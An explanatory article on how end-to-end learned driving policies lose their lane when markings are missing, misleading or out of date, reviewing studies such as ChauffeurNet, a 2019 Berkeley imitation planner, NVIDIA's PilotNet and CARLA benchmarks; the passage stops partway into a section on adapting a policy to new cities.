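# How learned driving systems fail when lane markings are missing or misleading, and whether route information can make up for it

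## How a driving network sees its lane and its route

A learned driving policy is a neural network, trained on data, that turns what a car perceives into a planned path or into steering and speed commands. It replaces some or all of the separate programs for perception, prediction, planning and control that older self-driving cars run one after another. Such a network can steer by lane markings, among other things, but real roads do not always have them. Where the paint is missing, worn or out of date, learned policies have left their lane or crossed to the wrong side of the road. A planner from Berkeley did so in simulation in 2019, even though it always had the route. How much a car can infer about its lane from the route depends on the route's form, which can be anything from two words to a line of points a metre apart.

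### What goes in and what comes out

The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the possible inputs to a driving network as camera images, laser scans, radar, the car's own motion, maps, turn commands, goal points and plain language. The network outputs either steering and throttle values or, more often now, a path made up of points for the next few seconds, which a separate controller converts into steering and braking.

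For lane keeping, the main difference between driving policies is whether they take camera images or a bird's-eye view, a top-down picture of the road around the car. For *End-to-End Learning of Driving Models with Surround-View Cameras and Route Planners*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) mounted eight cameras on a car roof, one every 45 degrees, and trained a network to output a steering angle and a speed. A camera-based network like this has to get any cues about the car's position in its lane from the images.

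Waymo's ChauffeurNet (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) takes a stack of top-down images as input, with the car always at the same spot in the frame. One image shows the road map with its lanes, kerbs, stop signs and crossings. Others show traffic lights, speed limits, the intended route, the car's recent positions, and every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian as a box. The network outputs future positions for the car, each with a heading and a speed.

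Where lane paint has worn away, the camera image lacks the line, but a bird's-eye view drawn from a map still shows it as surveyed, whether or not it is still correct. Many newer policies compute the bird's-eye view from their own cameras, so faded paint can be missing from that view too.

### What marks a lane

A driver can find the lane from painted lines, kerbs, the edge of the asphalt, signs, and where other vehicles drive or park. Paint is the most precise of these cues, but it is often absent. In the United States, the Federal Highway Administration's *Markings* (2023), part of its Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices, requires a centre line on paved, undivided two-way roads if they have three or more lanes, or if they are main or feeder streets in towns that are at least 20 feet wide and carry at least 6,000 vehicles a day. It requires edge lines on freeways, expressways and the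 busier rural main roads. Below those thresholds, markings are recommended on some roads and optional on the rest, so a quiet residential street can legally have none. A road agency may also omit the edge line where a kerb or a row of parked cars already shows the edge.

Junctions often lack lane markings by design. Edge lines should stop where another road joins, and dotted lines through the junction are added for skewed, curved or otherwise confusing layouts. Agencies must remove markings that no longer apply "as soon as practicable", but until then old and new lines can both be visible.

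Under the FHWA manual, yellow lines along the road separate traffic travelling in opposite directions, and white lines separate traffic travelling the same way. Yellow also marks the left-hand edge of one-way streets, ramps and each half of a divided highway, while the right-hand edge is white. Americans drive on the right, so the yellow line should be on the driver's left, except in shared left-turn lanes and reversible lanes, which have yellow on both sides. On an ordinary two-lane road, a car with the yellow line on its right is in the oncoming lane, even if it is centred between two lines. If a policy learned to stay between lines regardless of their colour, that training would not lead it to correct the error.

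The rule of keeping yellow lines on the left does not apply in every country. The United Nations' *Protocol on Road Markings* (1985), which binds a number of European states, makes road markings white, reserves yellow for lines that prohibit or restrict parking and standing, and requires another colour for temporary markings. In Britain, rule 127 in The Highway Code's *Lines and lane markings on the road* describes a broken white centre line, and the Code's *Road markings* page lists yellow lines at the road edge as waiting restrictions. Because British drivers keep left, these yellow lines also tend to be on their left, next to the kerb. A network that learned in Arizona to keep yellow on its left would therefore behave correctly in London only by coincidence.

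### Four forms of route information

A network cannot determine its route from lane cues alone. Hecker and colleagues point out that, without route information, a network can alternate between the branches of a fork because the same view is compatible with several correct actions. Route information removes that ambiguity, and it comes in four forms.

A single junction can serve as the example for all of them. Two streets, each with one lane per direction, cross at right angles in an American town. The car arrives from the south, and its route turns left, to the west. The junction has no painted markings inside it. To end up on the correct side of the yellow line, the car has to go past the near half of the western street, which is for oncoming traffic, and enter the far half.

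The **turn command** for this junction is only "turn left". It specifies the street but not where the turn begins, how wide it should be or which half of the street to enter, so the policy has to get all of that from its sensors. The command can also be wrong. Datasets of real driving usually have no commands, so researchers infer them from where the recorded driver went over a fixed time or distance. *Unveiling the Surprising Efficacy of Navigation Understanding in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Hua, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows a car going forward through a roundabout that was labelled "turn left" because of its sideways movement. It also describes a driver who changes lanes early for a distant turn while the label is still "go forward".

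A **target point** is a single coordinate on the route ahead, say 20 metres into the western street. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that researchers use for closed-loop tests, the point lies in the centre of the lane. At our junction, it therefore shows which half of the street to enter, which the command does not. It doesn't show what path to take there, and a straight line from the stop line to the point cuts the corner and runs through the oncoming lane.

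Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, traced how CARLA's test software produces this signal. The software fills in a sparse route until the points lie about 1 metre apart, attaches a turn command to each, and passes the policy one point and its command. The distance to the point shrinks as the car approaches, then jumps when the software switches to the next point. How far ahead the point lies depends on the spacing the software uses, which need not match the training data, so two policies that both receive a target point can get rather different information. In the data they examined, the median distance was 4.94 metres, while the original test software for the same benchmark put the point roughly ten times as far ahead.

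A **route line** is the full series of points along the route, listed or drawn for the policy. For our left turn, it shows where the turn starts, how it curves and where it ends. Whether it also shows the lane depends on the map it comes from. CARLA's line follows lane centres. Hecker and colleagues took theirs from OpenStreetMap, a free map maintained by volunteers, as 300 coordinates one metre apart. An ordinary map usually stores a two-way street as one line along its middle, so a car that followed that line exactly would straddle the yellow centre line. No route line shows the stopped bus or the construction site. Human drivers leave the planned route to get around such obstacles, and Hecker and colleagues consider those departures exactly what a driving model should learn.

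A **navigation map** is the picture a phone app shows of the streets, their names and the highlighted route. Hecker and colleagues also tried using one, by recording the screen of a TomTom app during their drives. The map shows the shape of a junction, such as four arms at right angles or the circle of a roundabout, whereas a command gives only a direction. It mostly leaves out road widths, kerbs and exact lanes, and satellite positioning can put the car's marker metres from its true place.

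An HD map records lane lines and road boundaries to within centimetres or decimetres, and describes the road regardless of the trip. For our junction it would contain both halves of the western street, the corner kerb and normally a lane through the unpainted middle of the crossing. With a current HD map and an accurate position, a car could keep its lane on unpainted asphalt. However, each road has to be surveyed first, and again whenever it changes, which is part of the appeal of policies that need less map data.

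### Learning from recorded driving

Most learned policies are trained by imitation learning, which adjusts the network until its outputs match the recorded driving of an expert. The expert may be a person or, in a simulator, a program. Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error to maximize a reward, is less common.

Pure imitation can fail even with a lot of data. Bansal and colleagues trained a model this way on 30 million examples, about 60 days of continuous driving, and it would still get stuck behind a car parked in a narrow street, or hit it. After a first small mistake, the model is in a situation it has rarely seen. Good drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so recordings contain few examples of a car half a metre off centre and pointing towards the kerb.

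At 50 km/h, a heading error of one degree moves a car sideways by about 24 centimetres every second. A car 1.9 metres wide, centred in a 3.5-metre lane, has 80 centimetres to spare on each side, so it reaches the line in a little over three seconds. As the car drifts, the network's inputs look less like its training data, its outputs become less reliable, and each error makes the next one more likely. A visible lane line makes the drift apparent in the image, but on bare asphalt there may be little to show it.

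Bansal and colleagues countered this by adding artificial driving errors to the training data. They took recorded drives, displaced the car at the midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to the original endpoint. This let the network train on recoveries that were missing from the recorded drives. They weighted each artificial example a tenth as much as a real one so that the network would not learn to swerve habitually.

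Networks trained by imitation can also learn shortcuts, which are cues that predict the right action in the training data but fail where that link breaks. Bansal and colleagues gave their network the car's own recent positions. In recordings, a car about to stop at a stop sign is already slowing down, so a network can learn to brake whenever its past positions show braking, without using the sign. When it drives by itself, nobody begins the braking for it, and it runs the sign. To prevent this, Bansal and colleagues deleted the past positions from half the training examples. Route information can also become a shortcut. Guan and colleagues warn that a model may rely on route signals and underuse its camera input.

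### Two kinds of test

An open-loop test would miss the stop-sign problem because it compares predicted paths with recorded ones without letting the policy control the car. The past positions come from the human driver, who did brake, so the faulty network appears to work. In a closed-loop test, the policy's own actions determine its next inputs, and the car fails to stop. Only this kind of test reveals errors that accumulate.

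NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded real scenes, falls in between. The policy plans once, and the software rolls the plan out for four seconds while the other vehicles move as they did in the recording. The score covers collisions, staying on the drivable surface, time to collision, progress and comfort. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes this as open-loop testing with simulation-based metrics because the policy can't react during the rollout. The original version has no score that directly penalises a path on the wrong side of a yellow line. Version 2 adds scores for driving direction and lane keeping, and a second round of testing from synthetic viewpoints that depend on the first plan.

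CARLA is fully closed-loop, but its scenery is artificial. Its main measure, the driving score, is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for infractions, so completing 80 per cent of a route with a penalty factor of 0.7 gives a score of 56 out of 100. Planners can drive differently and still get similar scores. In *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of highway work zones, two planners scored 0.65 and 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1 over 85 simulated routes, although one got further and the other committed fewer infractions.

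The test software can also do some of the steering. Bench2Drive, a widely used set of 220 CARLA routes, comes with a controller that in some situations discards the policy's steering and aims the car at the target point. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues disabled this override on ten of the routes. The driving score of the planner UniAD fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while that of VAD, another planner, barely changed (52.37 to 52.49). They also tested a dummy policy that ignored every sensor, drove at 5 metres per second and steered at the target point. It scored 48.57, so a car could score close to 50 on these routes without perceiving its lane, though ten routes are a small sample.

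## Three failures of the 2019 Berkeley planner in simulation

The dummy policy on Bench2Drive could ignore its sensors because a fixed rule steered it toward the next point on its route. A trained network instead receives the route as one of several inputs, and training determines how closely it follows the route. Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019), in *Deep Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in Generic Urban Scenarios*, trained such a network at the University of California, Berkeley, and gave it the full route in every frame. In testing, it steered away from a route that had a yellow line on the right, left its lane on a road without markings, and hit the fence of a small roundabout.

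The planner is seven years old and was small even then, so its scores don't show what learned driving can do today. It is still a useful case because the simulator supplied the road, the route and the position of every vehicle without error, so a blurred camera image or a faulty position fix can't explain the failures. The remaining possible causes are the design of the input, the training and the controllers.

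### A drawn map instead of a camera image

The Berkeley software draws a 192-by-192-pixel picture of a 40-by-40-metre area ten times a second. The car always sits at the same spot in the picture, so the network's view extends 32 metres ahead, 8 metres behind and 20 metres to either side. The picture contains yellow and white lane lines from CARLA's HD map, the route as a thick blue line, and the vehicles as boxes. Each pixel covers about 21 centimetres, so a 3.5-metre lane is about 17 pixels wide.

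The lane markings in this study are therefore lines drawn from a map, and each line is either in the map or absent. The network's input does not include paint, glare or shadows. An unmarked road gives the network much less information than it gives a person, who can still see kerbs, parked cars and the edge of the asphalt. The Berkeley input has no road boundary, so without lane lines it contains only the blue route line and the vehicle boxes.

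Chen and colleagues argue that a policy trained on such pictures should transfer easily from simulation to real roads, because the pictures look the same in both. They also skipped tests in new weather, since rain doesn't change the picture. Both arguments assume that the picture is accurate. They acknowledge that a real car can't get the true state of the road from a simulator, and that the effect of perception errors still needs study.

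### Training and control

The expert was the same program that drove the other 100 cars in the simulated town. It picked a random direction at each junction, followed the route, slowed for vehicles ahead and stopped at red lights. About five hours of simulation produced 120,000 frames, of which Chen and colleagues used 100,000 for training and 20,000 for evaluation. At ten frames per second, the training set is less than three hours of driving, compared with the 60 days used to train Waymo's ChauffeurNet.

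Each frame was paired with the path the expert drove next, expressed relative to the car's current position. The network learned to predict that path from the frame. This training rewards predictions that are close to the expert's path, regardless of what is beside it, and the authors say their model has no concept of collision.

They also added noise to the expert's controls for one second in every eight, so the recordings included the car leaving its normal path and the expert bringing it back. The artificial displacements in ChauffeurNet's training data served the same purpose, but here the expert actually drove the recoveries.

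When the planner drives, a tracking controller converts its predicted path into an acceleration and a steering angle. A safety controller then checks this command against the surrounding vehicles. For each of them, it computes a safety index:

φ = D − d² − α·ḋ

Here d is the distance to the other vehicle, ḋ is the rate at which that distance changes, and D and α are constants. The distance is measured with an ellipse, so that a metre to the side counts for more than a metre along the road. Otherwise every car in the next lane would look like a threat. A positive φ means danger. With invented values of D = 60 and α = 5, a vehicle that stays 8 metres behind gives φ = 60 − 64 = −4, which is safe. If the same vehicle closes in at 5 metres per second, ḋ is −5 and φ rises to 21.

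Once φ reaches zero, the controller allows only combinations of acceleration and steering that make φ fall at or above a minimum rate. It picks the one closest to the original command, weighting changes in acceleration and steering separately. If several vehicles are close, the command must meet this condition for each of them. The calculation does not take lane lines, the route or fences into account.

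### What each component contributed

Chen and colleagues trained three versions of the planner, M0, M1 and M2, in CARLA's Town03 and tested them there and in a new town, Town01. Where the table gives two numbers, the first is for Town03 and the second is for Town01. The success rates come from 50 trials for each model and scenario.

| | M0 | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation | no | yes | yes |
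| Safety controller | no | no | yes |
| Open-loop error (m) | 0.16 / 0.44 | 0.18 / 0.29 | – |
| Success at the intersection | 16% | 96% | 100% |
| Success at the roundabout | 12% | 84% | 96% |
| Kilometres between lane departures | 0.30 / 0.29 | 6.92 / 3.77 | 17.7 / 5.9 |
| Kilometres between collisions | 0.81 / 0.44 | 3.95 / 4.53 | 8.88 / 11.7 |

Most of the improvement came with data augmentation. M0 got through the intersection in 8 of 50 trials and M1 in 48, with the same route line in the picture. The safety controller's effect is less clear from the success rates. At the roundabout, successes rose from 42 to 48 of 50 with the controller, but a standard significance test gives a p-value of about 0.09, so the difference could be due to chance.

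M0 is the study's best evidence of what a drawn route can do by itself. It received the route at every moment and still left its lane about every 300 metres. In the same town, with the same route information, M1 drove 23 times as far before leaving its lane.

Chen and colleagues describe the problem only as an inability to recover from abnormal states. A likely cause is that M0 had hardly any training examples of steering back to the blue line after drifting away from it. The picture moves with the car, so as long as the expert drives along its route, the line passes through nearly the same pixels beneath the car in every training frame. If the car drifts half a metre to the left, the line shifts two or three pixels to the right. A human would understand that the car should return to the line, but the network learned only from what the expert did in similar pictures. The disturbed recordings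 supplied the missing examples.

M2's advantage over M1 in lane keeping is more surprising, because the safety controller has no information about lanes. It still raised the distance between departures from 6.92 to 17.7 kilometres in the training town. The authors don't explain this. M1 may often have left its lane during or after a close encounter with another vehicle, and the controller may have prevented many of those encounters. If so, some of M1's departures had little to do with how well it could locate the lane.

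In the new town, Town01, M2's collisions became rarer, but its lane departures became three times as frequent. The increase is surprising because Town01 has almost no curves and no roundabout, but the way Chen and colleagues count departures may partly explain it. They count a departure when the car runs into the opposite lane or onto the sidewalk. Town01 has only single-lane roads, so a car that drifts far enough will do one or the other. On a wider road in Town03, it might instead drift into a neighbouring lane with traffic in the same direction, which doesn't count as a departure.

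These figures are also based on few events. Each model drove 50 five-minute trials per town, or just over four hours. At an assumed average of 20 km/h, that is about 83 kilometres, so one departure every 17.7 kilometres would mean only about five departures.

### A low prediction error hid a bad driver

In the training town, M0 had a slightly lower open-loop error than M1, 0.16 metres against 0.18. Both errors are smaller than one pixel of the input picture. Anyone choosing by this error would have picked M0, which failed 42 of 50 times at the intersection. The test frames came from the expert's driving, so they rarely included the situations that M0's own driving led to. In the new town, the better model, M1, did have the lower error, but even an error of 0.44 metres would hardly have indicated a car leaving its lane every 300 metres.

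Bansal and colleagues had seen the same reversal with ChauffeurNet. Their plain imitation model made smaller open-loop errors than the final model but drove far worse. Codevilla and colleagues tested 45 driving models both open-loop and closed-loop. According to *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020), mean squared error correlated only weakly with closed-loop success (r = 0.39), while mean absolute error correlated more strongly (r above 0.6).

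Newer planners still have this problem. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared seven planners and found no significant correlation between displacement error and driving score. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, but the ranks in their table give about −0.14. UniAD had the smallest displacement error and the second-lowest driving score. Similarly, in *Lao Siji* (2026), a study that trains a driving model in reconstructions of real scenes, longer offline imitation produced the lowest open-loop error in its group of variants but added the most scenes with a score of zero for an at-fault failure.

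Other open-loop measures can be more informative. Across eight planners, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM's combined score and the closed-loop driving score on Bench2Drive. Unlike displacement error, NAVSIM's score doesn't measure how closely a planner follows the recorded path. Eight planners is a small sample, and some ranked differently on the two benchmarks. SafeDrive, for example, ranked third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive, which Wang and colleagues attribute to overly cautious driving.

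### The comparison with camera-based systems

Chen and colleagues conclude that M2 outperforms the existing learned systems, and it has the better results in their comparison. But they took the rival figures from other papers, whose systems drove in different towns and used different inputs. *CARLA*, by Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), is the source for a modular pipeline with separate perception and planning, an imitation-learning network and a reinforcement-learning network. The fourth rival, CAL, comes from *Conditional Affordance Learning for Driving in Urban Environments*, by Sauer, Savinov and Geiger (2018). CAL estimates a few quantities from camera images, such as the distance to the lane centre, and passes them to a conventional controller.

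| System | Main input | Route information | Training town, new town | Kilometres between lane departures | Kilometres between collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular pipeline | camera | turn commands | Town01, Town02 | 10.2 / 0.45 | 10.0 / 0.44 |
| Imitation learning | camera | turn commands | Town01, Town02 | 12.9 / 0.76 | 3.26 / 0.40 |
| Reinforcement learning | camera | turn commands | Town01, Town02 | 0.18 / 0.23 | 0.42 / 0.23 |
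| CAL | camera | turn commands | Town01, Town02 | 6.1 / 0.88 | 2.5 / 0.36 |
| Berkeley M2 | drawn map | route line | Town03, Town01 | 17.7 / 5.9 | 8.88 / 11.7 |

The Berkeley planner was tested in a new town that all four rivals had trained in. CARLA's documentation, in *3rd. Maps and navigation*, describes Town01 as a basic layout of T-junctions, Town02 as a smaller version of it, and Town03 as the most complex map. M2 therefore moved from a difficult town to an easier one, while the others moved between two simple towns. The Berkeley tests also had no pedestrians.

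The original papers on the rival systems count entering the opposite lane and entering the sidewalk separately, and Chen and colleagues copied only the shorter of the two distances between incidents, which makes the rivals look better than they were. The imitation network entered the opposite lane every 33.4 kilometres and the sidewalk every 12.9, so if these were separate events, it did one or the other about every 9.3 kilometres. For collisions, Chen and colleagues say they used the smaller of the vehicle and bicycle figures, but their numbers match the smaller of the car and static-object figures in the original tables. CAL's 2.5 and 0.36 kilometres are both for static objects. Sauer and colleagues explain that their car sometimes slid along a roadside railing and kept adding to that count, so these two figures partly reflect the counting method.

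The comparison can't separate the effect of M2's route line from that of its map. M2 had a route line, while the other systems received only turn commands, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe as weaker than the directions of an ordinary GPS app because they contain no geometric information. But M2 also had a perfect drawing of the lane lines and perfect vehicle positions. Dosovitskiy and colleagues attribute the collapse of their systems in Town02 to its unfamiliar textures and 3D models, which a drawn map doesn't contain.

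### What the failure cases can establish

Chen and colleagues came across the three failures during their evaluation and present one picture of each. They don't report how often each failure occurred or whether M0, M1 or M2 was driving. A single case is enough to prove that a drawn route doesn't always keep this planner in its lane, but not to show how often the planner leaves it. The cause is also unclear because Chen and colleagues didn't rerun the scene with one element changed, for instance with the lane lines added or the other vehicle removed.

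The paper leaves simple lane following out of its results because M2 succeeded at it every time. But the failures with the yellow line and on the unmarked road happened on ordinary stretches of lane, so either an earlier model was driving or the lane-following test didn't include roads like these.

### The yellow line on the right

In this case, the simulation placed the car in a lane with the yellow line on its right, as if it were in the oncoming lane. The route followed this lane, but the planner planned a path away from it, towards what looked like the correct side. Chen and colleagues count this as a failure to follow the route and also as a sign that the policy has learned something about road structure.

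The lane lines and the route were both in the picture, so missing information can't explain the failure. The two cues contradicted each other, and the planner followed the lines. The paper doesn't discuss why, but the training data may explain it. The expert drove its route in lanes that normally had yellow on the left, so a network could match its path by following the blue route line, by keeping yellow on the left, or by some mixture of the two. If the planner learned to keep yellow on the left as a shortcut, it would go wrong when the two cues disagreed.

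A more precise route wouldn't have helped, because the route line already ran through the intended lane. Training scenes in which route and colour disagree might have helped if the expert responded correctly, but the correct response is less obvious. The route was correct by definition in the simulator. On a real road, an outdated map could send a car into an oncoming lane, and the planner would then be right to follow the yellow line instead of its route. Always following the blue route line would therefore fix the Berkeley case but fail when the map is wrong. Adding each lane's direction of travel to the drawing would resolve the conflict in simulation, but on a real road that information would come from a map that can also be out of date.

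### The road without lines

The failure on the unmarked road bears most directly on whether route information can replace lane markings. The picture showed the route but no lane lines, and the car left its lane when a fast vehicle was behind it. Chen and colleagues suggest that more information, such as the road boundary, should help.

The missing road boundary is a plausible but incomplete explanation for the car leaving the road. A boundary would have shown the network how far the car could stray before leaving the road, which the blue line didn't. But the blue line did show where to drive, and a car that followed it wouldn't have needed a boundary. The paper also links the departure to the vehicle behind, which a missing boundary doesn't explain.

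The network may also have reacted badly to the vehicle approaching from behind, though the paper doesn't examine this. The expert had a rule for vehicles ahead but apparently none for vehicles behind, so the recordings contained no sensible response to copy. All the cars in the simulation ran the same program, so one closing in quickly from behind was probably rare in the training pictures. On a marked road, the network could still have steered by the familiar lane lines, but without them the unusual box showing that vehicle was one of the few things in the picture.

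It would also have appeared late, because the view reaches only 8 metres behind the car's reference point. At a closing speed of 5 metres per second (18 km/h), a vehicle entering the picture there covers the 8 metres in 1.6 seconds, or 16 frames. If the reference point is the centre of a car 4.6 metres long, the gap to the rear bumper is 5.7 metres, which the vehicle covers in 1.1 seconds. A vehicle ahead at the same closing speed would be visible for 6.4 seconds. These times are calculated from the dimensions of the picture; Chen and colleagues don't mention the short rear view as a cause.

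If M2 was driving, the safety controller is another possible cause. A vehicle that approaches quickly raises φ, and the controller then has to change the acceleration or the steering. When the vehicle is directly behind, steering does little at first to increase the distance, so the controller would mainly speed up. When the vehicle is slightly to one side, for example because it is starting to overtake, steering away becomes effective, and the elliptical distance gives extra weight to space gained sideways. The controller has no lane term, so it could steer the car out of its lane. This explanation is also inferred from the formula, and rerunning the scene with the controller switched off would have tested it.

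A month after the first version of the imitation paper, the same group's *Model-free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Urban Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka, 2019) used nearly the same 40-metre picture, but showed drivable road in grey and everything else in black. That system was trained and tested on a busy roundabout, so its results don't show whether the grey surface would have kept the earlier planner in its lane on an unmarked road. *Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) combines drivable areas, lane markings and the blue route in one picture, but the system produces this picture from camera and laser data to make its view of the road understandable to people. Because it uses sensors instead of a perfect map, it is subject to perception errors that the 2019 planner avoided.

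### The fence at the small roundabout

In the last case, the car hit the fence at a small roundabout. Chen and colleagues attribute the crash to the model's lack of any concept of collision and propose reinforcement learning with a penalty for hitting obstacles. They took up this approach in their roundabout study a month later.

The explanation fits the training method. Imitation learning gives a path 30 centimetres to one side of the expert's the same penalty whether that side has open asphalt or a fence. Small roundabouts also leave less room for such errors. On a curve with a radius of 10 metres, the rear wheels of a car with a 2.8-metre wheelbase run about 40 centimetres inside the path of the front wheels. That uses up half of the 80 centimetres the car has to spare on the inner side of a 3.5-metre lane. These dimensions are illustrative because the paper doesn't give the roundabout's.

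This roundabout was probably not the one in the success-rate test either. CARLA's *Town 3* page describes a residential cul-de-sac and a central roundabout around a monument. The small roundabout might be the turning circle of that cul-de-sac, but the paper doesn't give its location. If it is the turning circle, the 96 per cent success rate at the other roundabout is weak evidence of how well the planner handles this one, and the expert may have driven there only a few times.

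The paper's explanation omits a limitation of the input picture, which shows lane lines, the route and vehicles, but not fences. The safety controller didn't account for the fence either, because it computes distances only to other vehicles. One could add a fence to that calculation, but an ellipse around a single point fits a long curved barrier poorly.

With a collision penalty, the network would therefore have lost points for hitting obstacles that its input didn't show. It could still have learned to drive more slowly or keep closer to the blue line where the route curves tightly, since that is where it would have lost points in training, and this might well have prevented the crash. But the same training would not have taught it to be careful near a fence beside a gentle curve if nothing in the picture distinguished the fence from open ground.

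## What driving networks steer by when the lines are missing

A camera image of an unmarked road still shows kerbs, grass and parked cars, unlike the Berkeley planner's drawn map. Networks that steer from camera images can use these cues, and researchers reported a decade ago that one such network could follow unmarked roads without any route information. Finding out which cues a network uses is harder, and a cue that works on the training roads may be absent on other roads.

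### NVIDIA's steering network

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes a network, trained at the chip maker NVIDIA, that turns the image from one front-facing camera directly into a steering command. The command is 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. It is zero on a straight road, 0.02 for a right-hand bend with a 50-metre radius and −0.02 for a left-hand bend of the same radius.

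The training data came from about 72 hours of driving, mostly in New Jersey. It covered two-lane roads with and without markings, residential streets with parked cars, and unpaved roads, in weather that included fog and snow. The human driver's steering was the only training signal, so nobody labelled lines or road edges. Bojarski and colleagues kept only the frames in which the driver stayed in a lane, so the network learned to follow a road but had no way to choose between two roads.

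The network also had to learn to recover from drifting. Two extra cameras behind the windscreen recorded the view from further left and right, and software distorted the images to imitate other shifts and rotations of the car. Each altered image came with a steering command that would return the car to its lane within two seconds.

On a typical drive from the NVIDIA office to a nearby town, the car steered itself about 98 per cent of the time, not counting lane changes and turns onto other roads. The researchers' simulator tests assumed that each human takeover lasts six seconds. If that also held on the road, 98 per cent would mean one takeover every five minutes. The car also drove 10 miles on a divided highway without a takeover. According to the paper's abstract, the network can drive on local roads without markings, on unpaved roads and in parking lots, but the paper gives no separate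 figure for any of these. The car could therefore have done much worse than 98 per cent on the unmarked stretches.

When Bojarski and colleagues gave the network an image of an unpaved road, the activations of its first two layers clearly showed the road's outline. An image of a forest with no road produced mostly noise. The network had evidently learned to detect road edges, though that alone doesn't prove that it steered by them.

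### Which parts of the image control the steering

A year later, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning*, tested this. The network, by then called PilotNet, has five convolutional layers. Each produces a set of feature maps, which are grids of numbers that are high wherever the layer responds to some pattern in the image. Maps from the early layers are detailed, and those from the later layers are coarser. The method combines them as follows:

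1. Average all the feature maps in each layer, which leaves one map per layer.
2. Enlarge the top layer's map to the size of the map below it.
3. Multiply the two maps point by point.
4. Enlarge the result, multiply it by the next map down, and repeat until the result is as large as the camera image.
5. Rescale the values to between 0 and 1 and lay them over the image.

Because of the multiplication, a region stands out only if all the layers respond to it. In an invented example, a lane line scores 0.8 in a lower layer and 0.9 in the layer above, which gives 0.72, while a crosswalk line scores 0.9 and 0.1, which gives 0.09. In one of the paper's own examples, the method highlighted the lane lines and the bases of nearby cars but not a crosswalk line. In an image of a street without lines, it highlighted the parked cars along the edge. In another, it highlighted the grass beside the road.

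The network responds strongly to a highlighted region, but that region may not affect the steering. To test whether it does, Bojarski and colleagues shifted parts of the image sideways and recorded how the steering command changed. They shifted only the highlighted pixels plus a margin of 30 pixels, then only the remaining pixels, and finally the whole image. If the network steers by a row of parked cars, shifting the cars to the left should make it steer left, as it would if the whole road had moved. Shifting the background should make little difference.

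The median change in steering across 200 images matched this prediction. Shifting the highlighted regions changed the steering in proportion to the size of the shift, and by nearly as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect.

This is good evidence that the highlighted regions controlled the steering, since the experiment changed one thing and measured the result. It's weaker evidence about unmarked roads, because the median covers all 200 images and there is no separate result for roads without lines. The 30-pixel margin also takes in some surrounding road surface, so the test can't distinguish the effect of a parked car from that of the road edge next to it.

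A network that steers by objects along the road can lose its lane when those objects change. This may have happened to NVIDIA at a 2017 trade show in Las Vegas, described in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020). The team had trained PilotNet on recordings of the demonstration course made in rainy weather. When the sun came out, the car drove worse. Then the fencing and banners around the course changed, and the car no longer stayed in its lanes. Retraining with the new lighting and objects fixed both problems. The network had probably learned to steer by the old fencing and banners, though the lighting had also changed. The paper gives no numbers for this incident, but the account is unflattering to NVIDIA, which makes it somewhat more believable.

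NVIDIA reported that by 2020 its best version of PilotNet could steer on highways for an average of about 500 kilometres between takeovers, using one camera and no map. Highways are among the best-marked roads.

### A visible line that the policy ignored

Clearly visible lane markings can also be useless to a policy. *Simulation-Based Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Autonomous Driving* (Osiński, Jakubowski et al., 2019) trained policies in CARLA and tested them on a full-size car, in more than 400 drives on nine short routes. The policy received a small front-camera image, a version of that image with each pixel labelled as road, marking or anything else, the car's speed and acceleration, and a turn command.

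The first policies were trained only in Town01 and Town02, where all the road markings are double lines. When tested on recorded footage of real roads, they did not respond to single lines. Adding maps with single lines to the training solved the problem. A person sees single and double lines as the same kind of thing, but nothing in the original training had required the policies to treat them alike. Because the test used recorded footage, it doesn't show how badly a car would have driven.

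In another of their experiments, a model that received only the labelled image, with no colours or textures, drove just slightly worse than the standard model on the real car. This suggests that a separate network that recognises the road surface could supply much of what a policy needs where markings are missing. The labelled image still showed markings, though, so the result doesn't prove that road edges are enough by themselves.

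### A route that ran over the kerb

In the same project, the driving policy learned to drive over a kerb because its training route was faulty. During training, the policy earned rewards for following a reference path made of checkpoints joined by straight lines. On one bend, the checkpoints were too far apart, so the line between them crossed the kerb. Osiński and colleagues noticed this only when the real car drove in a similar way.

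The distance between checkpoints matters more than one might expect. On a bend of radius R, a straight line between two points a distance c apart passes inside the curve by at most

s = R − √(R² − c²/4)

For a radius of 20 metres and points 10 metres apart, s is about 0.6 metres. With 0.8 metres to spare on each side, a car would narrowly stay inside its lane. With points 20 metres apart, s rises to 2.7 metres, which takes the car well out of the lane. The paper doesn't give the radius or the spacing, so these dimensions are only an illustration.

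The policy never received the checkpoints as an input. On the real road it had a camera image of the bend and a turn command, and neither required it to cross the kerb. The network had learned the mistake from the reward, so better route information during the drive would not have corrected it. Closer checkpoints during training probably would have. Osiński and colleagues add that they would have hoped for a method that learned from all the other bends, where the car could avoid the kerb.

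### A goal without a road

A policy that relies on a map for the road layout can fail when the map is blank. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained by imitation in one city, then adapted to another with reinforcement learning in a simulator built from the second city's lane map. The policy receives nearby lanes, road edges and vehicles, its own motion and the position of its goal, but no camera images.

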